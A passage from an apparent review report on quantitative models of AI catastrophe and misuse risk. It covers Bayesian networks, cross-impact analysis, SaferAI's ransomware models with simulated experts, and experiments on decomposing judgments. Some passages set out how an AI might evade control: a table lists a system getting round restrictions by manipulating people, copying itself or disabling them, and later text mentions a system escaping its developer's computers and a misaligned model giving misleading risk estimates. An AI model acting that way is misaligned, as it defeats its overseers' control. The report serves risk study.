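Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences who claims no expertise in AI, produced a network with numbers throughout. It was a response to the Future Fund contest that also prompted Froolow's essay on uncertainty. Pilditch took the inputs mainly from existing estimates by AI experts and other writers, and used a simulation to carry the uncertainty about them through to the result.

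| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 1.7% (± 1.3) | 6.5% (± 4.3) |
| The same, assuming someone has built artificial general intelligence by then | 5.3% (± 3.4) | 11.2% (± 6.9) |

The 1.7% is a third of Carlsmith's 5.1% for the same date, but most of the difference comes from how likely the technology is to arrive by then. The network implies only about a 32% chance that general AI will exist by 2070 (1.7% divided by 5.3%), while Carlsmith gave 65% for the technology as he defined it. If the technology does arrive, the network's estimate is 5.3% and Carlsmith's is 7.9%. Those figures are more relevant to anyone who expects it well before 2070.

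Pilditch argues that simple chains go wrong because they hide some of the causes. In a toy example, there is a 30% chance that building general AI is feasible and, if it is, an 80% chance that someone builds it, so the overall chance that it gets built is 24%. Pilditch then adds a second cause, a 60% chance that anyone has an incentive to build it. If general AI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is now 90% with an incentive and 5% without. The overall chance falls to 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 17%.

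The fall from 24% to 17% doesn't show that the first estimate was too high, though Pilditch treats it as the correction of an overestimate. The new figures imply that someone builds a feasible system 56% of the time, which contradicts the earlier 80%, and we can't determine from the network which is right. A person who was confident in the 80% could keep it by raising the chance of an incentive from 60% to 88%. Adding the cause usefully exposed an inconsistency, but we would need another reason to trust the detailed judgments over the summary one.

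A network has a clearer advantage when one cause affects several steps. For example, a strong incentive may lead people both to build a system and to deploy it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a strong incentive, and each step has an 80% chance with it and a 20% chance without it. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and treating the steps as independent gives a 25% chance of both. The network gives 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 34%. The Analytica rebuild and Froolow's survey did not capture this dependence.

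### Extracting networks from text

Building these models by hand is slow, so Meyer (2025) built AMTAIR, the system described earlier that uses a language model to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* reports that AMTAIR extracted Carlsmith's argument in minutes instead of weeks, but calls the validation "preliminary".

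Carlsmith's report is an unusually easy test because it already has numbered premises, a clear order and a probability for each step. Most essays about AI risk have none of these. If the writer gave no probabilities, the language model has to infer them from phrases such as "quite likely", and the network will contain numbers that the writer never chose. A harder test would be to give the same essay to several people and several language models, see how much their networks differed, and ask the essay's writer which network, if any, was right.

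Even the numbers in a well-known argument can change as people pass them on. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, cites the MTAIR report for Carlsmith's six probabilities and lists them as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Carlsmith's own were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The chapter gives a total of about 5%, but its six figures multiply to 6.4%. The list comes from the chapter's introduction, not from the software's output. It shows that such errors are easy to make, and that readers can catch them quickly when the inputs are explicit.

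### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is less demanding than a Bayesian network because experts consider only two events at a time. A typical version works like this:

1. Analysts list the events that matter, such as a major AI accident or a treaty on AI.
2. Experts give each event a starting probability.
3. For each pair, they judge how the first event would change the probability of the second, and the other way round.
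4. A computer picks an event at random and uses its probability to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events and picks another, until it has settled them all.
5. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability.

The experts' answers can easily contradict each other. Suppose they give a treaty an 80% chance and an accident a 30% chance, but say that an accident would have a 50% chance if there were a treaty. There would then be a 40% chance of both a treaty and an accident, which is impossible if the chance of an accident is only 30%. The analysts need a rule for resolving such conflicts, and that rule affects the model's result.

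Koessler and Schuett name one application of cross-impact analysis to AI, a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues. They say the study used the technique to relate the main factors in the global development of AI and generate scenarios from them. Used this way, the technique explores possible futures, which is different from calculating the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and Schuett "encourage" AI companies to use it, which is the mildest of their three levels of recommendation.

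A later version, cross-impact balance, uses no probabilities. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) presents it partly as an answer to critics who thought expert judgments too weak a basis for complex calculations. Experts score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A scenario assigns one state to each factor. A state's total score is the sum of the influences on it from the other factors' assigned states, and the scenario is consistent if no factor has a state that scores higher than the one assigned.

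This invented matrix has three factors with two states each. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Competition: intense | Competition: mild | Testing: thorough | Testing: rushed | Rules: strict | Rules: light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intense competition** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Mild competition** | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Thorough testing** | −1 | +1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
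| **Rushed testing** | +1 | −1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Strict rules** | −2 | +2 | +3 | −3 | – | – |
| **Light rules** | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

A scenario with intense competition, thorough testing and light rules is inconsistent, because intense competition and light rules would push developers to rush. Thorough testing receives −2 from intense competition and −1 from light rules, a total of −3, while rushed testing receives +3. Of the eight possible scenarios, only two pass the check for every factor. One has intense competition, rushed testing and light rules, and the other has mild competition, thorough testing and strict rules.

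Now suppose we think rushed testing causes accidents and accidents lead voters to demand regulation. We change the influence of rushed testing to +2 for strict rules and −2 for light ones. In the scenario with intense competition, strict rules now score −1 + 2 = +1 and light rules score −1, so the scenario is no longer consistent. If the rules become strict, competition and testing also change, and we end up in the other scenario. Changing one judgment about how voters react to accidents has removed the dangerous scenario from the list, and readers can't see this from the final scenarios without the matrix.

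The method can rule out most scenarios. In Weimer-Jehle's example of five acquaintances who each hold one of three opinions, only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one, and the scores can't be converted into the chance of a catastrophe.

Larger matrices take a lot of work, and Ross and Ross (2026) gave that work to a language model in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a study of Germany's energy transition rather than AI risk. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts, in fields such as regulation and infrastructure. The simulated experts argued over each item, recorded their disagreements and then had to agree on an answer. They settled on 15 factors with three states each, which requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, and gave every score a confidence rating. A program then varied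 the scores according to those ratings to produce many possible pathways to 2050.

Outsiders can check the reasoning behind any score in the full transcripts, but these run to more than 250,000 words, and few people will read that much. The bigger problem is that five characters played by one model probably share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts, which might help a little.

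### The cost of detail

A variable with ten yes-or-no causes has a 1,024-entry table, which an expert would need about 34 hours to fill in at two minutes per entry. Cross-impact analysis of ten events needs 90 pairwise judgments, which would take three hours at the same speed. Jackson and colleagues count 45 pairs for ten parameters, and each pair needs two judgments here because the effect of a treaty on accidents can differ from the effect of accidents on a treaty.

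Pairwise judgments take less effort because they omit some interactions between conditions. For example, two conditions may be fairly harmless separately but dangerous together, which a full table can record directly. Modellers who want to keep a Bayesian network but avoid huge tables face a similar trade-off. One common shortcut, the noisy-OR, assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Ten causes then need only ten numbers, plus one for harm with no listed cause.

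The noisy-OR shortcut can greatly understate the risk when two problems make each other worse. In the small network at the start of the report, the chance of serious harm was 1% if the system was aligned and well tested, 10% if it was misaligned but well tested, 5% if it was aligned but weakly tested, and 50% if it was both misaligned and weakly tested. A noisy-OR that matches the first three figures gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 ÷ 0.99), or about 14%, for the last case instead of 50%.

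The modeller can also group the causes. If five of them affect harm only through the quality of testing, and the other five only through the quality of regulation, the network needs two tables of 32 entries and one of four, or 68 numbers instead of 1,024. If the grouping is wrong, though, the model has a structural error that more careful estimates of those numbers won't fix.

### Why a race doesn't fit in a Bayesian network

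If one of two developers in a race cuts corners on safety, the other is more likely to do so, which puts more pressure on the first. Drawing this influence takes an arrow in each direction, and the arrows form a loop.

Bayesian networks forbid loops because the rule for combining their probabilities fails when variables depend on each other in a circle. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of cutting corners if the other does, and a 10% chance otherwise. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 0.81 for both cutting corners, 0.81 for neither, and 0.01 for each case in which only one does. These add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. The products are therefore not valid probabilities, even though each conditional probability is a reasonable description of how one developer reacts to the other.

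The usual solution is to give each developer a separate variable for each year. What one developer does this year then depends on what the other did last year, and the arrows only point forward in time. If both start out careful and follow the same 90% and 10% rule, the chance that a given developer is cutting corners is 10% after one year, 18% after two and 34% after five. This is a valid Bayesian network, but it has many more variables, and the modeller has to decide how quickly the developers react. If they respond every month, the chance gets close to 50% within about a year.

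Jackson and colleagues, some of whom helped develop a Bayesian-network method for setting risk thresholds, list feedback among its limits. Cross-impact balance handles loops more easily. In the invented matrix above, competition and testing can affect each other, and the method searches for combinations that are stable under those influences. But it doesn't produce probabilities, so neither method offers an easy way to calculate how likely a race is to end badly.

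### Could extinction risk be "invisible to science"?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, raise a more basic doubt about formal models. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the arguments for the hypothesis.

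They illustrate the idea with the argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however careful the calculations. By the same reasoning, each step of the argument about extinction sets a requirement for any model used to test it.

| Step in the argument | What a model needs |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness and harm are hard to define | "Help" and "harm" can't be ready-made options for the AI system |
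| A system with the wrong goal has reason to disrupt the world, because it can use almost anything as a resource | Almost everything in the model can be changed or taken apart |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough system would get around any restrictions | At least one way round them, such as manipulating others, copying itself, disabling the restriction or doing something its designers did not foresee |

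Kovarik and colleagues add two general requirements. The modellers must have tried to represent reality, and experts must be able to find, for each goal, a strategy they can prove is nearly the best. Simple games can allow such proofs but leave out most of the table, while the real world contains all of it but is far too complicated for proofs. Since each requirement seems to make a model more complex, they suspect that any informative model will be too hard to analyse. Experiments might need increasingly powerful AI systems, which could themselves be dangerous. Current scientific methods might therefore fail to detect a real risk of extinction from AI.

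The requirements are convincing, and Kovarik and colleagues show that certain simple models leave out something essential. But they only suggest, and do not prove, that every model with all the essentials is too complex.

A test can be useful without the whole table. The argument depends on all four steps, so good evidence against one would undermine it. Researchers don't need to model human extinction to study whether a system gets around restrictions. The paper's example is a boat-racing game in which an AI system went in circles instead of finishing the race, which its designers hadn't foreseen. Kovarik and colleagues accept that separate studies of smaller questions could be informative, and that a model too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Establishing the full argument would be harder, because the steps might each hold separately but not together.

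Proof is also a higher standard than most risk models try to meet. ASI-PATH and Pilditch's network are meant to organise judgments about probability, not to derive an AI system's best strategy. The hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme, so even a proof of it would not settle the main practical question of how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, or whether anyone will build one.

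The table does show a real limit of these networks, though. In ASI-PATH, "people fail to give the system safe goals" is a box with a probability. The model doesn't contain goals, or people trying to specify them, so it can't show why they would fail or how often. It can only combine someone's existing beliefs about that failure with other beliefs. A narrative can describe the missing mechanism in as much detail as the writer likes, including how a system might manipulate people or use technologies that nobody foresaw, but describing a mechanism doesn't show that it would work. If formal analysis can't capture the risk, that doesn't justify more confidence in the narratives.

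## Quantified models of AI misuse since 2025

Risk models are easier to build when the harm already happens without AI. Criminals break into companies and hold their files to ransom, so modellers can start from past attacks and ask what AI changes. Since 2025, this approach has produced cyberattack models with numerical estimates, which ASI-PATH and the MTAIR map lack.

The most detailed ones come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method, which borrows from nuclear safety studies and has six steps:

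1. **Choose scenarios.** Modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this can give 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and favour attacks that are common or that AI is likely to help with.
2. **Divide each scenario into parts.** For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
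3. **Estimate each part without AI**, using past incidents and statistics.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI systems can do.** In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that are cheap to run on each new system.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each part**, supposing that attackers had a system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. **Simulate the total.** A program draws a value for each part from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of annual harm.

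The narrow questions in the second step are easier to answer, and they show where a defence would help most. But they can miss routes that nobody listed, which an expert estimating the overall chance of "getting into the network" could allow for. Experts who estimate smaller pieces may also each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers might not describe any attack that could really happen.

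SaferAI tested its review process for the third step by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests the review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a plausible mistake would be harder to catch than a planted one.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. In one, a criminal group enters a small company's network through software exposed to the internet, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The group is at the third of five levels, which range from amateurs to the most capable states.

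The modellers divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They assumed that each step either succeeds or fails, and that the attack needs all of them. The chance of success is therefore a chain like Carlsmith's:

P(attack succeeds) = ∏ P(step i succeeds | the previous step succeeded, B)

Here B is the hardest benchmark task the attackers' AI system can solve, or the baseline if they have no useful AI. The table uses invented figures to show how the four parts combine.

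| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 | 100% |

None of the four parts doubles, but the harm rises to 3.6 times its original level. (The last column compares the logarithms of the ratios, as the study does, because the parts multiply.) Across the study's nine scenarios, no single part was consistently the main cause of the increase.

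The "with AI" figures in the real model depend on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each of ten quantities in the ransomware scenario at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates per person. Each set had a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and answered again.

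No data connect solving a hacking puzzle with success at ransomware, so experts had to estimate the link. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another, apparently without considering the baseline, gave a figure a third as large. The benchmarks also fit some scenarios badly. The largest estimated increase in harm from the AI systems of late 2025 was for phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark measures how well a system can deceive people.

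For the ransomware scenario, the experts expected more harm both with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. Their estimates were so skewed that the average increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. An insurer would still need the average, but it depends on a minority of very high results, which are the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

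The simulation avoids one weakness of the Analytica rebuild of Carlsmith's argument. The rebuild combined one reviewer's pessimistic estimates with another's optimistic ones, whereas each run of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert. If that expert is pessimistic about several parts of the model, the run uses the pessimistic estimates for all of them.

The estimates are probably too high because the modellers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. They defend the first assumption by pointing out that people can still get around the safeguards on leading systems, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

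### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario, because covering all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates. For the other eight, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The modellers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

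The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be 2.7% of the human figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), even if the two groups agreed exactly on the chance of success. The actual gap in the estimated increase in harm was smaller, but it could exceed a factor of ten.

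The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but as with Ross and Ross's simulated panel, this is weak evidence that they were right. They were sometimes inconsistent, predicting less harm from a more capable AI system even though their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a powerful state and ransomware against large companies, the model shows AI *reducing* the harm. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the way the model turns a range into an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses

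average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 5, a range from 1 to 50, and an average of about 11.8. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely value is 6, with a range from 3 to 9. The average falls to 6, even though the most likely value rose. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average in this way. A reader who saw only the final chart could easily mistake the drop for a finding about AI and espionage.

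### How quickly the benchmarks aged

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. The modellers set the level for October 2025 at 55%, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treated a system that could solve every task as a future possibility.

A benchmark loses its value once AI systems can solve nearly every task, because the systems' scores are then too similar to compare them. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop worried about this. They also mention a welcome move towards open-ended tests that are closer to real attacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

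The SaferAI scale has the same limit. Once a system can solve every task in both benchmarks, the risk model's estimate stays the same however much more capable the attackers' AI becomes. The modellers could switch to harder benchmarks, but they would then need new estimates from the experts, which take weeks or months to obtain.

Reaching the top of the scale would let researchers compare the increases predicted for that level with what happens to real companies. Murray and colleagues suggest this kind of check, in which researchers would review the model if a predicted tenfold rise in damage didn't appear. The check would be rough because reports of cybercrime losses vary widely and rarely record whether the attackers used AI.

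### Thresholds and bands

AI companies' safety frameworks often call for extra safeguards when a system gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise such wording as too vague to enforce. They propose a Bayesian network that would give the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and would update that probability as new evidence arrived.

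Their example is phishing. The network includes factors for both attack and defence, such as how well an AI system writes and how well email filters work, and its final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The evidence they collected suggests that AI can help both attackers and defenders. In one experiment, automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms.

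A network can combine evidence like this with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a small imaginary experiment. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would open a certain email, and we count that opinion as 20 observations, 6 of which are openings. If 40 out of 80 employees then open it in a real test, the combined estimate is 46 out of 100, or 46%. The modeller's choice of 20 affects the estimate a lot at first, but less as data accumulate.

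Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration and give no probability that AI has crossed the threshold. An employee opening an email is also far removed from their sample threshold, which concerns attackers outpacing cyber defence or a dramatic shift in the threats people face. They found plenty of published information to put into small trial networks, but no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. Even with good probabilities, they write, society would still have to decide what level of risk is intolerable.

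*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for assessing the risks of misuse, accidents and loss of control. Assessors work through a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harms become possible. They also look at pairs of items, since a system with both hacking knowledge and access to a power company's network is more dangerous than a system with only one of them. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm and place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, avoiding exact probabilities because many of the events have no precedent. A workbook combines these ratings into a report card.

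Bands make the uncertainty easier to see, but they can get very wide. If a harm requires three steps and each has a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Bands can also hide important changes. In the invented ransomware example, annual harm rose from $20 million to $72 million, but both figures would fall in a $10 million to $100 million band. The framework seems more useful for finding dangers nobody had listed than for measuring how much a new AI system adds to a familiar danger.

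### Can rough models still be useful?

The report of the 2026 workshop with 22 experts, published in September, criticizes all this work, although Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto are among its co-authors. Besides the doubts about independent parameters, false accuracy and the lack of outcomes to test against, Jackson and colleagues worry that using simulated experts is circular, because the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those being assessed. They also warn that adding the missing links between parameters may not help if the numbers for those links are too uncertain.

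Their main reply is that a model can be useful even if its estimate of total harm is wrong. They recommend building several models with different assumptions, and argue that agreement on which interventions work best may matter more than agreement on the amount of harm. Where the models disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions most affect the results.

This is a good argument for some decisions. Suppose one model estimates annual harm from an attack at $20 million and another at $200 million, but both find that faster software updates would prevent 30% of it and staff training 10%. If the two measures cost about the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose the updates. But if training costs $5 million, it would save $2 million under the first model and $20 million under the second, so it is worth buying only if the second is right. A regulator with a fixed limit on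 acceptable harm would have the same problem.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. Models that use the same benchmarks and the same language model in the role of an expert could all rank the interventions wrongly for the same reason. Because no set of scenarios is complete, workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe.

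### From misuse to loss of control

SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control as well, but loss of control lacks much of what the cyber models rely on. Murray and colleagues note that it has no baseline without AI. If the harm without AI is zero, experts can't express AI's effect as a multiple of it and have to estimate the whole risk directly. The cyber models already have this problem with attacks that nobody has yet attempted.

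Modellers also have no counts of attackers or attempts, and no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue to help them identify the steps. A hacking benchmark might help estimate whether a system could escape from its developer's computers, but not whether it would try. Simulated experts are also harder to trust here than on ransomware, since a misaligned system might have a reason to give misleading estimates.

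Researchers can measure some of the conditions that might lead to loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score that multiplies ratings of an AI system on several risk factors. In simulated long tasks, systems with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.57. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failures. GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that measuring ability alone would miss part of the risk. But the score measures how close a system is to dangerous conditions, and the failures occurred in contained simulations. Turning the score into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing how often such failures happen in real use and how often people would fail to stop them.

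## Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

The chains, networks and cyberattack models described so far all rely on the assumption that people judge the parts of a question better than the whole. Experimenters can test this assumption on questions with known answers. Most of their work concerns quantities, such as how much tobacco a country grows. They have done much less work on the probabilities of events, which a model of AI catastrophe needs.

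### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business-school students up to five questions each. Half answered directly, and the others answered a series of smaller questions whose answers the experimenters then combined. To estimate how many Americans dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, the second group estimated the population, the share of people in education, the share of those in high school, and the share of high-school students who dropped out.

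The experimenters measured error as a ratio, so an answer of twice or half the true value scored 2. Students who broke the question into parts did worse than those who guessed directly in only one of 13 comparisons, and the method helped most with the quantities students knew least about. Both groups estimated the number of families in the country well, but on tobacco production, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts.

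A larger study found that decomposition can also make estimates less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. They expected decomposition to help when the answer was very large and very uncertain. Decomposition reduced the average error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones.

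| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

People have little feel for very large numbers. The 1975 paper misprinted one answer as 66.5 billion postcards instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without question. Breaking an estimate into parts helps by replacing a very large number with smaller ones.

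Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants into parts had the opposite effect. The answer is only 2,800, but one of the parts was the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about two. They also disagreed as much about each part as about the answer. So whether people know more about the parts than about the whole is probably a better guide to when splitting a question helps than the size of the answer.

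Breaking a judgment into parts looks promising for some models of AI misuse. Their parts include quantities such as the number of ransomware groups and the damage from a typical attack, and modellers can look some of these up. The chance that people would fail to contain a misaligned system is harder to break down, because none of its parts is a known figure like the population of a country.

Who chooses the parts may also matter. In a side experiment, Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to break two problems into parts themselves and gave another 11 a ready-made breakdown. The first group did worse on both problems, although the difference could have been due to chance.

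### Does decomposition improve calibration?

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. Those who worked in parts expected 32.6% to be that close, but only 9.0% were. Their overconfidence was smaller, at 23.6 percentage points instead of 28.0, because they were less confident, not because more of their answers were close.

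Two 1993 experiments that asked for full probability distributions instead of single estimates seem to disagree. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no improvement in calibration from decomposition, while Hora, Dodd and Hora found that it helped. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that three quantities for which Hora and colleagues found better accuracy had at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's annual sales in Hawaii. But Henrion and colleagues gave their participants the US population, and the participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so that study seems to have met the main condition for decomposition to help.

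Another possible explanation is the way ranges combine. If the errors in the parts are independent, the range for the product will be about as well calibrated as the ranges for the parts. But if someone tends to guess too high on every part, a calculation that assumes independence will make the range too narrow. With three equally uncertain parts and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the range will be about 71% as wide as it should be. Two experiments could therefore get different results from the same method if their questions differed in how strongly people's errors were correlated.

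### How errors combine

When a modeller multiplies several estimates, their logarithmic errors add up. If there are k estimates with independent logarithmic errors, each with a standard deviation of s, the logarithmic error of the product has a standard deviation of s√k. The error therefore grows with the number of estimates, but less than proportionally, because some of the individual errors cancel.

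If a direct guess has a logarithmic error of d, working in parts is better only when

s√k < d, or s < d/√k.

For six parts, 1/√6 is about 0.41, so people must judge each part with less than 41% of the error of a direct guess. If direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 10, the estimate of each part must typically be within a factor of about 2.6 of the true value.

The requirement gets stricter when the parts' errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the total error is s√(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)). The table shows the largest error each part can have, as a share of the error of a direct guess, before decomposition makes the estimate worse.

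| Number of parts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 33% |
| 6 | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| 10 | 32% | 16% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the six estimates in the earlier example have to be within a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.6. MacGregor and Armstrong illustrate shared error with two parts that are both 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high. With six such parts, the product would be almost three times the true value.

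People's errors about Carlsmith's six steps are probably correlated too, but the formula applies only roughly to chains of probabilities, since a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, Carlsmith's 95% for his last step could be far too high but at most five percentage points too low.

Dividing a question further is worthwhile only if the new parts bring in knowledge that the old ones left out. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) notes that analysts have largely chosen the level of detail by judgment, although both that choice and how the parts are recombined can change the result significantly. MacGregor's review chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

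### Probabilities of single events

The best experimental support for decomposing probabilities comes from averages, which behave differently from chains. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Sometimes they gave a probability directly. At other times they judged how likely a related fact was to be true, and how likely their answer would be with and without it. The experimenters combined these judgments with the usual rule:

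P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

The combined probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. According to the paper, this is because averaging cancels random errors and moderates answers that are too extreme.

Breaking a judgment into parts can reduce random error even when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. Suppose B has a 50% chance, and A has a 60% chance with B and a 40% chance without it. If someone judges each of these three numbers with an independent error of 10 percentage points, the error in the combined estimate of A is about 7 points, compared with 10 for a direct judgment with the same error. The advantage disappears if B makes a big difference to A. If A's chances are 90% with B and 10% without it, the combined error is about 11 points, because a mistake about B matters much more. *The Reliability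 of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for random errors of this kind.

A Bayesian network uses both operations. In the small network at the start of the report, each row multiplies probabilities, and the total is an average of the chances of harm, weighted by how likely each case is. Carlsmith's six-step estimate uses only multiplication. The 1996 experiments therefore support the averaging step in a network but provide little evidence about a chain like Carlsmith's.

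These experiments also don't settle whether breaking a judgment into parts improves forecasts. General-knowledge questions differ from predictions because the answer already exists and the student may partly remember it. And when untrained people have forecast compound events, combining their separate and conditional probabilities has produced results no better calibrated than their direct forecasts.

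An online review, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, looked for tests of multiplying conditional probabilities in yes-or-no forecasts. It relies mainly on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few comparisons with a control group. The survey's successful examples mostly involved separating trends and seasonal patterns in a series of numbers, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards an event. The survey also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if people tire of answering questions.

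The review's conclusion seems right for chains like Carlsmith's. It doesn't mention the 1996 experiments, which involve probabilities, but those tested averages rather than chains. A commenter pointed out that the evidence against multiplying steps was as weak as the evidence for it, and the writer agreed to change the title. The multiple-stage fallacy, the claim that long chains make events look too unlikely, therefore also lacks good experimental support.

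Even a favourable result might have another explanation. A commenter on an earlier version of the review, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, argued that people who have to divide a question probably think about it for longer. The review's writer proposed a test that would deal with this problem by giving both groups 20 minutes per forecast. Four people could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but 70 is probably far too few to detect a modest improvement.

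### Missing branches

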